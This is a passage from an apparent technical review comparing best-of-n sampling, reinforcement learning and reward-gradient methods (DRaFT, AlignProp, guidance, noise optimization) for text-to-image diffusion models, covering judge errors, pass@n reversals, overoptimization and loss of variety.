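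The evidence is stronger for the vision-language judge's error, which was clear in both human checks and remained significant after correction for the study's many statistical tests. The detector judge's error had the same direction in both checks but could have been due to chance in the second. Teams can avoid relying on either judge by having people label the selected images from both methods, since labels on random images alone are not enough.

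These errors also weaken the first claim from the language-model evidence, that best-of-n and RL give similar quality at equal reward. On prompts with known objects, the GenEval reward and the official GenEval code passed 81–86% of the correct RL images but only 56–70% of the correct best-of-16 images. If the two methods had equal GenEval scores, people would probably find more of the best-of-16 images correct. The vision-language picker chose these best-of-16 images, and the result might be different for images picked by the GenEval reward itself.

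The third claim is that both methods eventually overoptimize, but Bhatnagar found little sign of a decline for best-of-n. With the vision-language picker, accuracy over all prompts was still rising at n = 32. On the new-object prompts, it peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. That drop is too small to establish overoptimization, and 32 is small compared with the values of n that Gao and colleagues used. Bhatnagar did not measure KL, so the study can't test the second claim.

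### Other generators, text rendering and limits

A similar pattern appeared with FLUX.1-dev, another flow model. A single image from the base model was correct for 46.0% of the prompts, compared with 70.3% for a version trained with *Flow-GRPO*'s method. With a perfect picker, it took 6.4 base images to match one RL image. With the vision-language picker, best-of-16 was 8.1 points behind RL. As before, the vision-language judge alone showed almost no gap. No person had checked these images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Bhatnagar also didn't tune FLUX.1-dev's default guidance scale for best-of-n, which may have disadvantaged the base model.

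Best-of-n did much better at rendering text, where an accurate picker is available. On 200 prompts for images containing particular words, the base model succeeded 32.8% of the time, and a model trained on an automatic text-reading reward succeeded 57.5% of the time. With the same text reader as the picker, 5.6 base images matched one RL image, close to the 3.3 needed with a perfect picker. With the general vision-language picker, 32 were not enough. This supports the broad language-model finding that best-of-n can rival RL, provided that the reward used for both training and picking is a good picker. However, the result depends on a single automatic judge, and in a check of 60 images, about one in five of those the judge passed were wrong.

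Bhatnagar used public RL-tuned models and could not vary how long they had trained, so each exchange rate applies to a particular model, not to RL in general. Best-of-16 was 10.9 points behind a second *Flow-GRPO* run but level with a run without the KL penalty, which was less accurate on these prompts. A model trained with another RL method, DiffusionNFT, had an exchange rate of 5.2 with a perfect picker.

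Three people provided all the labels, and two of them did nearly all of the human checks. Most images have only one label. The two main labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images that both judged in the first check, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results. Labellers could not see which model made an image. One labeller tried to guess the model for 48 images and got 20 right, which is no better than chance. The other two did not take this test.

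The test prompts probably favor RL, because they use the same GenEval wording as the RL training prompts. A team whose users write longer or freer descriptions should repeat the count on its own prompts. The judges also checked only whether the image matched the prompt. Best-of-16 and RL images scored about the same on PickScore and a separate aesthetic score, but the RL model's images for a given prompt were more alike. Accuracy doesn't measure this loss of variety, which matters to users who want several different images.

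### RL against best-of-n in *X-Omni*

Geng and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to RL, using a different kind of generator. Their model, X-Omni, generates image tokens, which a diffusion decoder turns into pixels. They fine-tuned it on example images, then trained it with GRPO. The reward combined scores from two models of human preference, a vision-language model's rating of how well the image matched the prompt, and a score for correctly rendered text. Training on this reward is closer to RLHF than training on GenEval's detector is.

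During training, the RL model's average reward soon exceeded the best-of-n reward of the fine-tuned model. Geng and colleagues say that RL for language models, by contrast, often struggles to beat best-of-n from a fine-tuned model. Their discussion gives neither the value of n nor a source for the claim about language models. The evidence from text is mixed, since best-of-n beat RL in *WebGPT* but lost to PPO in *AlpacaFarm*.

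Without n, we can't work out from this result how many base images match one RL image. Suppose that the base model's rewards are normally distributed and RL raises the average by 2 standard deviations. RL then beats best-of-16, which averages 1.77 standard deviations above the base average, but loses to best-of-1,000, which averages 3.24. The comparison also scores images with the training reward, so it shows that RL raised that reward effectively but not that people would prefer its images.

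Geng and colleagues give two reasons why images might differ from text. The first is that fine-tuning trains the token model and the decoder separately, so the decoder never learns to handle the token model's mistakes. RL scores the finished image and can teach the token model to produce tokens that suit the decoder. Best-of-n can only choose among images already affected by the mismatch. This explanation is plausible for generators with two separately trained parts, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a model like Stable Diffusion 3.5.

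The second reason is that an image contains rich local detail in a complex spatial arrangement, and RL can learn from this efficiently because it optimizes the whole image. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect. Bhatnagar's results fit a narrower version of this claim, since RL had a clear lead on prompts that specified a layout but not on most others.

### One reward for training and for revising the prompt

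In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used one reward model both to train image generators and to improve their output without training. The 8-billion-parameter reward model writes a critique of an image, then scores it from 1 to 4 on up to four qualities, such as how well it follows the instruction. For training, DiffusionNFT uses the average of these scores as the reward. To improve output without training, the reward model rewrites the prompt if any score is below 3, and the generator makes one new image from the revised prompt.

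The direct comparisons in the tables are for image editing, where the generator changes an existing picture according to an instruction. The three benchmarks use different scales, but a higher score is better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Editing model | Original | After RL | With prompt revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.52 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| ImgEdit-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.27 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
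| GEdit-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.51 | 7.37 | 7.23 |
| GEdit-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 7.56 | 8.29 | 8.33 |
| PICA-Bench | FLUX.1 Kontext | 41.07 | 44.25 | 48.12 |
| PICA-Bench | Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.71 | 54.11 | 55.65 |

Prompt revision scored higher in five of the six rows, but the paper is inconsistent about what the last column means. Its abstract presents prompt revision as an alternative to RL that leaves the weights unchanged. A passage in the results describes the ImgEdit-Bench scores as coming from prompt revision on top of the RL-tuned models. If that passage is right, those scores show only that revision improves RL-tuned models. The GEdit-Bench score for FLUX.1 Kontext fits the abstract better, because if revision had been applied to the RL-tuned model, it would have lowered that model's score from 7.37 to 7.23.

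Even under the first reading, this is not a result about best-of-n, because the method never compares two images and keeps the better one. It also samples from a different distribution, since the second image comes from a new prompt. A better prompt can make a rare image common, which best-of-n can't do at a moderate n. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generators already had abilities that the original prompts failed to bring out, but they acknowledge that the revised prompts may simply have added useful context. The comparison therefore supports the general idea that extra work at sampling time can rival RL, but it doesn't show how many base images match one RL image.

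The study has clearer evidence on overoptimization. When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator Qwen-Image on MultiReward, a reward that gives only a single score, the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly deteriorated. The model's score on UniGenBench++, a separate benchmark, fell from 78.36 to 75.61. This supports the claim that RL overoptimizes learned rewards on images too, though the experiment didn't include best-of-n for comparison. Training on the critique-writing reward instead raised Qwen-Image's score to 82.60. The same reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall UniGenBench++ score from 60.71 to 70.56, but its score for rendering text fell from 15.23 to 10.05.

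## Repeat the comparison with many samples

The exchange rate compares several base-model images with one image from the RL-tuned model. A team that can generate 16 images per prompt could also draw all 16 from the RL-tuned model, so it needs to know whether RL's lead at n = 1 remains when both models draw n samples. In language models, it often does not. For images, one study found that the public *Flow-GRPO* model lost its lead over the base model, while another found that it kept its lead.

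### The claim from language models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) compared base models with RL-tuned ones on mathematics, code and questions about pictures. They measured pass@n, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct, which equals the success rate of best-of-n with a perfect picker. They chose this over best-of-n with a real picker because they wanted to know which problems a model can solve at all, and a real picker can miss a correct answer.

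The mathematics experiments compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The RL-tuned models led at n = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once n reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points at n = 128. As RL training continued, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

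A model can guess the right answer despite faulty reasoning, and more samples give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid argument. The RL-tuned model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid argument. Guessing explains even less of the result for code, where an answer must pass a set of unit tests.

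Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Others dispute how general this is. Bhatnagar cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that longer training can enable a model to solve new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the result for standard RL and attributes it to the training signal, because RL has nothing to reinforce when no sample is correct. It also proposes that RL has extended a model's abilities if the model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of samples, a criterion that also applies to images.

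### How a lead at n = 1 can reverse

If a model passes a prompt with probability p, its pass@n on that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the base model passes 30% of the time on every prompt, and RL raises this to 90% on four fifths of the prompts and lowers it to 1% on the rest.

| n | Base model (%) | RL-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 81.5 |
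| 32 | 99.999 | 85.5 |

The base model moves ahead at n = 5. By then the RL-tuned model can barely improve on the prompts it does well on, and it still fails nearly all the others. If RL had raised the pass rate on the remaining fifth of prompts to 40%, the RL-tuned model would have led at every n. At large n, nearly all failures come from the prompts with the lowest pass rates, so the model that does worse on its hardest prompts eventually falls behind.

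The tilted distribution can't cause this reversal, because with a pass/fail reward it raises the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and an update that improves results on one prompt can worsen them on another.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses this conflict in a simplified model. A language model chooses at random among strategies that all prompts share, and RL makes a strategy more probable the better it does on average. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, one strategy can become more probable only if others become less so. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some group of prompts, every gain in pass@1 lowers the pass rate on some prompt. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success work on the base model's hardest prompts, the base model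 must overtake the RL-trained model at some n.

These assumptions can fail. If one strategy does at least as well as the others on every prompt, RL can shift towards it without lowering any pass rate. If RL lowers pass rates only on prompts that are not among the hardest, the curves may never cross. The theorems therefore explain how a reversal can arise, but they don't show that one must occur in an image model.

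Liu also gives a test that a team can run on its own data. For each threshold between 0 and 1, the team finds the share of prompts whose pass rate is below that threshold in each model, then subtracts one share from the other. The pass@n curves cross at most as many times as this difference changes sign as the threshold rises. In the example, for any threshold between 1% and 30%, 20% of prompts are below it with RL and none are with the other model. For any threshold between 30% and 90%, the share is still 20% with RL but 100% with the other model. The difference changes sign once, so the curves cross at most once.

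The test is least reliable for prompts that a model rarely passes, and these prompts determine the result at large n. If a model's true pass rate on a prompt is 5%, a sample of 32 images will contain no correct image 19% of the time, and the prompt will then look the same as one the model can never pass.

### The lead as an average over reward quantiles

Many image scores are graded, not pass/fail. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, show how RL's lead then depends on n. Let Q(u) be the reward at quantile u of a model's own images for a prompt, so that 90% of them score no higher than Q(0.9). The quantile of the best of n images has the density n × u^(n−1), so the average best-of-n reward is

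∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The weights are the same for both models. Subtracting one model's average from the other's gives

RL's lead at n = ∫₀¹ (Q_RL(u) − Q_base(u)) × n × u^(n−1) du

where the difference in brackets is an average over prompts. At n = 1 every quantile counts equally. At n = 128 the top 1% of images has 72% of the weight.

For instance, suppose that nine tenths of the base model's images score 0.2 and the rest score 0.8, and that RL changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.7. The lead is

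0.2 × 0.9^n − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^n)

The difference is 0.17 at n = 1, almost zero at n = 10 and −0.09 at n = 32. RL has improved nine images in ten, but a user who always receives the best of 32 gets a worse image than they would without RL.

The identity holds for any generator whose rewards have a finite average, as long as the same scorer both picks the image and measures the result. It doesn't predict what RL will do to a model's best images, so we need an experiment to find out.

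### Composition, text and preference

Wang and Ying compared RL-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the base model on prompts harder than the training prompts. They drew 128 images per prompt and averaged the best score over all subsets of size n. Only one subset has all 128 images, so the estimate at n = 128 has the most sampling noise.

The test of composition was GenEval2, whose 800 prompts combine more objects, attributes, counts and relations than GenEval's. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answers a question about each element of the prompt, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct answers. One missing element therefore lowers the score sharply; for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give a score of 0.34.

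| n | Base model | Official *Flow-GRPO* model | RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | +0.055 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | +0.036 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | +0.009 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | −0.002 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | −0.019 |

The RL model's lead disappears at about n = 32. Best-of-4 from the base model already scores 0.337, higher than a single RL image. Models trained with three other RL methods fell below the base model by n = 128, and an RL-tuned version of BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, did so by n = 64. On ConceptMix, another set of complex prompts, the base model was slightly ahead of *Flow-GRPO* at n = 8 and led by 0.854 to 0.823 at n = 128.

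The results also varied with prompt complexity. On GenEval2 prompts with three or four elements, RL helped a lot at n = 1, but the gain mostly vanished as n grew. On prompts with nine or ten elements, RL changed little at n = 1, and all four RL-tuned models trailed at n = 128.

Text rendering gave a different result. Wang and Ying took models trained with a text-reading reward and tested them on target text about twice as long as in training. RL stayed ahead at every n, but its lead shrank as the scores neared their maximum of 1, so the smaller lead is weak evidence about how the models' best images compare. If both models score close to 1, the team needs harder prompts.

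RL's lead on human preference stayed about the same as n grew. The models had trained on PickScore, and a different preference model, HPSv2, scored their images on new prompts. This test is the closest of the three to RLHF, because both scorers were trained on people's choices. It suggests that the language-model reversal may not apply to preference rewards, at least up to n = 128. However, HPSv2 both picked the images and scored them, so the lead could partly reflect features that HPSv2 rates more highly than people do.

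### Training for the best of several images

GRPO draws a group of images for each prompt but rewards each image for its own score. Wang and Ying's alternative, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), rewards an image for how much it raises the best score in a set. For sets of size k, an image's advantage is the average best score over the sets that contain it minus the average over the sets that don't.

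If three images score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages with k = 1 are 0.60, −0.15 and −0.45, so training treats the second image as clearly better than the third. With k = 2, the advantages are 0.50, −0.25 and −0.25. The two weaker images have the same advantage because replacing one with the other never changes the best score in a pair. QUPO uses a weighted sum of these advantages for k from 1 to 16 and leaves the rest of *Flow-GRPO* unchanged.

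On GenEval2, QUPO stayed ahead of the base model from n = 1, where it scored 0.229, to n = 128, where it scored 0.700. On ConceptMix, its final lead was only 0.856 to 0.854. QUPO mostly preserved the base model's best images and added little to them. On GenEval itself, it scored 0.88, below both the official *Flow-GRPO* model (0.95) and a *Flow-GRPO* run of the same length (0.91).

Stopping *Flow-GRPO* early did not have the same effect. An earlier checkpoint that matched QUPO's GenEval score of 0.88 fell behind the base model at n = 4 and reached only 0.632 at n = 128. This differs from Yue and colleagues' finding that performance at large n declined as training went on.

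*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar objective by another route. For rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises the average of ln p, where p is the chance that a sample exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. The link to best-of-k comes from the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all miss the threshold. Its average over thresholds is 1 minus the average best-of-k reward. The method therefore trains on every best-of-k reward at once, with weight 1/k. Wang and Ying show that QUPO with these weights has the same gradient as this method when both stop at the same k. In their tests, weights of 1/√k reached 0.700 at n = 128, compared with 0.692 for weights of 1/k.

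### Prompts that only one model solves

Bhatnagar found no reversal with the same *Flow-GRPO* model. With a perfect picker for both models, the RL model's lead over all 398 prompts fell from 26.8 points at n = 1 to 11.8 at n = 32. On the 156 prompts that were hard for at least one of the models, the RL model still led by 14.1 points at n = 128.

These averages don't show whether the RL model can solve prompts that the base model can't, so Bhatnagar counted those prompts. Each model had 128 tries on each hard prompt and 32 on each of the others. When only one model seemed to solve a prompt, a person confirmed that it had produced a correct image and checked the other model's ten highest-scoring images for any correct ones the judges had missed.

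| Prompts solved by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both models | 362 |
| Only the RL-tuned model | 20 |
| Only the base model | 3 |
| Neither model | 13 |

When the labellers agreed on stricter rules for doubtful colours and counts, the result was 20 against 5. With or without the stricter rules, RL extended the range of prompts the model could solve in 128 tries, which meets the criterion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

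Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on each of the 20 prompts that only RL had solved, and it solved 10 of them. Eight of the other 10 combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The base model may still be able to draw the 10 it failed, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and the person checked only the images that the automatic judges had passed. But a service can't draw 1,000 images for one request, so of the two methods, only RL is practical for such prompts.

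When single images generated from the same starting noise were compared, RL turned 51.7% of the base model's failures into successes and 7.7% of its successes into failures. It helped more on prompts where the base model was weaker. In the invented example, RL lost its lead because it lowered the pass rate on a fifth of the prompts. Here it helped most on the kind of prompts that decide the result at large n, which is consistent with it keeping its lead.

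### Why the two image studies differ

The number of samples can't fully explain why the two tests disagree. At n = 32, the base model had already caught up with RL in Wang and Ying's test, but RL still led by almost 12 points in Bhatnagar's. The guidance scale can't explain much of the difference either, since Bhatnagar got almost the same results at 7 as at 4.5, the scale Wang and Ying used.

The prompts are a more likely cause. Bhatnagar's prompts use the same wording as *Flow-GRPO*'s training prompts, and a fifth of them specify an object's position. GenEval2's prompts have a wider vocabulary and longer combinations. RL may have strengthened the skills GenEval tests while weakening some it doesn't. If so, the base model should catch up sooner for a team whose users write long, varied prompts than it did for Bhatnagar.

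The scores also differ in that one is graded and the other is pass/fail. Suppose the best base image has a graded score of 0.99, the best RL image has 0.93, and both are correct. RL is then 0.06 behind on the graded score but tied on the pass/fail score. A deficit of 0.019 at n = 128 therefore doesn't show that RL solves fewer prompts. Wang and Ying show two prompts on which the base model drew correct images more consistently than the RL-tuned models, but two examples don't measure how often this happens.

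Bhatnagar's pass@n curves probably overstate RL's lead, because the detector judge is biased against the base model. The count of 20 against 3 is better evidence because people checked it. Neither study varied the prompts and the score separately. Scoring Bhatnagar's stored images with the GenEval2 method would show how much of the difference comes from the score.

Using the same score to select images and to evaluate them can also hide scoring errors, which matter more as n grows. Suppose that one in 200 images from the base model is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score, and that RL has eliminated such images. At n = 128, the base model has a 47% chance of producing at least one. RL then appears to have lost the best images, when it has lost only images that the scorer overrated.

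Wang and Ying partly ruled this out by selecting images with Qwen3.5-9B and judging them with a different vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B. *Flow-GRPO* still fell behind at large n. An error specific to one scorer is therefore unlikely, but Bhatnagar found that vision-language judges from different families accepted the same wrong images. People would have to label the selected images to settle the question.

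A perfect picker also lets the base model catch up with fewer samples than it would need in practice. With Bhatnagar's vision-language picker, best-of-16 reached 77.8% from the RL-tuned model and 58.8% from the base model, so RL still led by 19.0 points. A team choosing between the models should therefore plot this curve with the picker it will deploy, up to the largest n it could use, because a crossing at n = 100 is irrelevant to a service that samples four images.

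### Loss of variety

An obvious explanation for a shrinking lead is that RL makes a model's images more alike, so extra samples add less. Nakano and colleagues gave the same explanation for *WebGPT*.

Both image studies found less variety after RL. Wang and Ying measured the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt with LPIPS, which compares image features from a neural network. The distance fell from 0.698 for the base model to 0.576 for *Flow-GRPO*. Bhatnagar used the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. With 32 images for one prompt, the base model scored 4.3 and the RL-tuned model 3.1. Some of the base model's variety comes from wrong images, but a difference remained among correct ones. Sets of eight correct images scored 2.6 for the base model and 2.2 for the RL-tuned model.

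Losing variety hurts best-of-n only when the lost images include the highest-scoring ones, though. A model that always generates the same correct image has no variety but a pass@n of 100%. QUPO's images were less varied than the base model's, with an LPIPS distance of 0.645, yet its best-of-128 score was higher.

A team that shows users several results at once should still measure variety, among the correct images only.

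## Allow for reward gradients

In the language-model comparisons, both best-of-n and RL used only the reward model's scores. For images, developers can often use the reward gradient too, either to train the generator or to improve a single image. This often takes far less compute than RL or best-of-n. So even if best-of-n matches RL on an image generator, a gradient method may do better than both.

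### Why text generation blocks the gradient

Suppose a language model has to write "left" or "right", gives "left" a probability of 0.6, and gets a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "left" if the number is below 0.6. A small change to the weights might raise the probability to 0.601, which raises the average reward. But for almost every random number, the sampler still writes the same word and gets the same reward, so the derivative of that single answer's reward with respect to the weights is zero.

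RL algorithms such as PPO avoid this problem by estimating the gradient of the average reward from scores alone. In the simplest version, they average this quantity over sampled answers:

reward × gradient of ln(probability of the answer)

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because one score for a whole answer doesn't show which words earned it.

A developer can also give the reward model a blend of the two words' input vectors, 60% "left" and 40% "right", instead of a sampled word. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so a gradient can pass through it, but it matches no real text, so the reward model's score may be unreliable. "Straight-through" methods score the sampled word and use the blend only to compute the gradient, which makes the gradient biased. The language-model comparisons used neither method.

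A diffusion sampler makes no discrete choices that would block the gradient. Each step adds a smooth function of the latent, and the decoder and most learned reward models are smooth too. An SDE sampler's random noise doesn't block the gradient either, because the sampler adds it to a mean that the network computes. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the reward with respect to the starting noise or the weights as a product of one factor per step. Long products can become unstable. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step makes the gradient grow 117-fold, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to 0.5% of its size.

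### What a gradient can save

A simple case shows how much compute a gradient can save. Let the starting noise z be a list of independent standard normal numbers, and let the reward be linear in it:

r = w · z

where w is a fixed direction of length 1. The reward then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 500 draws averages 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, and its KL divergence from the base model is ln 500 − 499/500, or 5.22 nats.

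The gradient of this reward is w everywhere. Adding 3.04 × w to every draw raises every reward by 3.04 and shifts the mean of the noise without changing its spread. The KL of this shift is half the square of its length, or 4.61 nats when computed from the unrounded gain. The shifted distribution is also the tilted distribution for a β of 0.33, so no method can reach this gain with less KL.

Four gradient steps of 0.76 are enough for the shift. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the four steps and a final sample take about as much compute as 13 ordinary samples. Best-of-500 uses only 13% more KL than the shift but almost 40 times as much compute. For a gain of 4 standard deviations, best-of-n needs about 19,000 samples, while the gradient method needs one or two more steps.

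The theorems showing that best-of-n is near-optimal hold in this example, but they are about KL, not compute. Real rewards are not linear, so the gradient direction changes from step to step, and too large a step can lower the reward. The saving on a real generator may therefore be much smaller.

### Fine-tuning through the sampler

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which trains a generator with the reward gradient. The program makes an image from random noise, scores it, and works backwards through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps to find how each weight affects the score. The update is

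new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of r(finished image)

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues presented a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023). They point out that RL methods for image generators ignore the reward gradient even when the reward model could supply it.

The main obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB with one image at a time, and that training through all 50 denoising steps would take about 1 TB. Training only LoRA weights halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, brings it down to 15 GB. AlignProp needs about twice the usual processing per training step.

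Neither team settled on using the full gradient for every update. When Prabhudesai and colleagues tried it, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. Clark and colleagues found that the full gradient outperformed RL, but gradients grew very large over many steps, and differentiating through only the last few steps worked better. The base model scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 raised the score to 0.303 with the gradient through all 50 steps, 0.343 with the last 10 and 0.347 with only the last one. The score reached 0.354 with DRaFT-LV, a variant that adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again in one step and sums the resulting gradients.

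Prabhudesai and colleagues instead chose a random number of steps between 0 and 50 for each update. In their tests, this worked better than using only the last step, so the best number of steps seems to depend on the training setup.

Using the reward gradient made training much faster than with DDPO, an early RL method for diffusion models. DRaFT raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score of 2.8 (on a scale ten times the usual one), while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. The base model already scored about 2.7, so this comparison covers only a small gain, and newer RL methods may narrow the gap. But people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% of the time for matching the prompt, so AlignProp's advantage was not limited to the reward score.

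DRaFT-LV also had the highest HPSv2 score in a comparison that included best-of-16 from the base model. The comparison was not matched for compute, because best-of-16 uses compute for sampling and DRaFT uses it mostly for training, which took about 8 hours on 16 Google TPU chips in the larger runs.

The comparison also scored outputs with the same reward used in training. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-LV on PickScore instead, it scored only 0.287 on HPSv2. Its gain over the base model was about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2, even though both scorers learned from human preferences. Training on HPSv2 with different prompts kept most of the gain, with a score of 0.335. The high score therefore depended more on using the same scorer for training and evaluation than on using the same prompts.

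### Adding the gradient during denoising

Guidance uses the reward gradient without changing the weights. It follows from the formula for the tilted distribution. If a program adds noise to images from that distribution, the gradient of the log-density at a noisy latent x is

base model's gradient + gradient of ln(average of e^(r/β))

where the average is over the finished images that the base model could still make from x. Computing this average would take many complete samples, so most methods use the reward of the preview instead:

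new latent = usual denoised latent + γ × gradient of r(preview)

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. Each guided step needs a backward pass through the generator, the decoder and the reward model.

Singh and colleagues compared guidance with best-of-n on images that had to match the style, face or brush strokes of a reference picture. They measured similarity to the reference separately from the reward that guided the images. One guidance method, DPS, raised this similarity by 12% over the base model and took 5.8 times as long per image. Best-of-n raised it by 7% and took 18.9 times as long. DPS also stayed slightly closer to the base model's images, as measured by FID. It was worse only at matching the prompt, by about one percentage point.

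Stronger guidance had larger side effects. Universal Guidance, which repeats the gradient calculation several times per step, raised similarity by 86% but took 88 times as long as the base model and lowered the prompt-matching score by 15%. In a separate test with an aesthetic reward, best-of-n raised the reward by 10% and three guidance methods raised it by 22–30%. However, the guidance methods had two to four times the FID of best-of-n, and their images matched the prompts less well.

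The toy problem in *CoDe* gave a similar result. Best-of-n had the highest win rate at a given KL, while strong guidance often moved nearly all the samples to the peak of the reward. In practice, guidance can therefore produce a much larger KL than the ideal shift in the linear example.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) measured how many samples a gradient can replace. Its method, UniCoDe, adds gradients to four partly denoised candidates and selects among them during denoising. The paper compared UniCoDe with CoDe, which selects the same way but without gradients. Rewards and times below are relative to one image from the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

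| Reward | Method | Average reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | CoDe, 4 candidates | 1.08 | 21.7 |
| Aesthetic score | CoDe, 40 candidates | 1.19 | 179.8 |
| Aesthetic score | UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 1.60 | 36.5 |
| PickScore | CoDe, 4 candidates | 1.054 | 5.7 |
| PickScore | CoDe, 40 candidates | 1.107 | 51.2 |
| PickScore | UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 1.116 | 13.5 |
| Small JPEG file | CoDe, 4 candidates | 1.68 | 5.0 |
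| Small JPEG file | CoDe, 40 candidates | 3.22 | 45.8 |
| Small JPEG file | UniCoDe, 4 candidates | 3.22 | 238.6 |

When the reward was the aesthetic score, four candidates with gradients scored higher than 40 without, in a fifth of the time. The advantage on PickScore was mainly speed. On the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, UniCoDe reached almost the same PickScore as CoDe with 30 candidates, in about a quarter of the time. These results favor gradients over repeated selection, but the table doesn't include plain best-of-n, and the same reward both guides generation and judges the images.

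The ranking reversed when the reward was JPEG size, which standard software computes without providing a gradient. Goyal and colleagues had to estimate the gradient from many scores, which made UniCoDe take about five times as long as CoDe for the same reward.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Noise optimization keeps the weights fixed and searches for a better starting noise for each image, as best-of-n does with an ODE sampler. Best-of-n tries random noises, while noise optimization improves one noise step by step. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, use the update

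new noise = old noise + learning rate × gradient of (K(noise) + weighted sum of rewards)

The rewards come from four scorers, HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. For noise z containing d numbers, K is

(d − 1) × ln‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

This term is largest when the length of z is √(d − 1), about the usual length of Gaussian noise. For a latent with 16,384 numbers, that is about 128. But K depends only on length, so it can't detect every kind of unusual noise. For example, a latent in which every number is 1 also has length 128 but looks nothing like random noise.

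Earlier noise-optimization methods took 10 to 40 minutes per image because they had to differentiate through a long sampler. ReNO uses generators that make an image in one step, which avoids multiplying gradients across many steps. With up to 50 updates, it takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. People preferred its images to those of SDXL, a larger multi-step model, nearly twice as often as the reverse. Eyring and colleagues also report that ReNO did better than SDXL at equal compute. But these results compare different generators, so they don't show how many random draws from the one-step generator it would take to match ReNO's images.

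A fair test should choose n so that best-of-n and noise optimization use about the same compute. Clark and colleagues found that 20 updates of DOODL, an earlier noise-optimization method, made sampling about 60 times slower. This matches the rule that a forward and a backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. The test should therefore compare 20 DOODL updates with best-of-60 and, by the same rule, 50 ReNO updates with about best-of-150. A comparison with best-of-16 would favor noise optimization by giving it more compute.

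*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) reports that noise optimization can rival fine-tuning without changing the model. The method's main limitation is that sampling takes much longer than usual, and as with best-of-n, every image requires the extra time.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

A pass/fail check gives no useful gradient. Suppose the prompt asks for three books, and a detector counts a book only if its confidence is at least 0.5. It finds three possible books, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Raising the last one to 0.45 leaves the count at two and the reward at zero, so the gradient is zero. Text-reading rewards that compare the letters read with the letters requested have the same problem. A closed model that returns only a score or a written answer also gives users no gradient, even if its network is differentiable.

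Using the detector's confidences as the reward would provide a gradient but also change the objective. The sum of the confidences keeps rising if the generator adds a fourth book. When Clark and colleagues trained a model to maximize a detector's score for strawberries, its fruit bowls contained more and more of them. This could be harmless if the request is to "add strawberries", but not if it is for exactly three.

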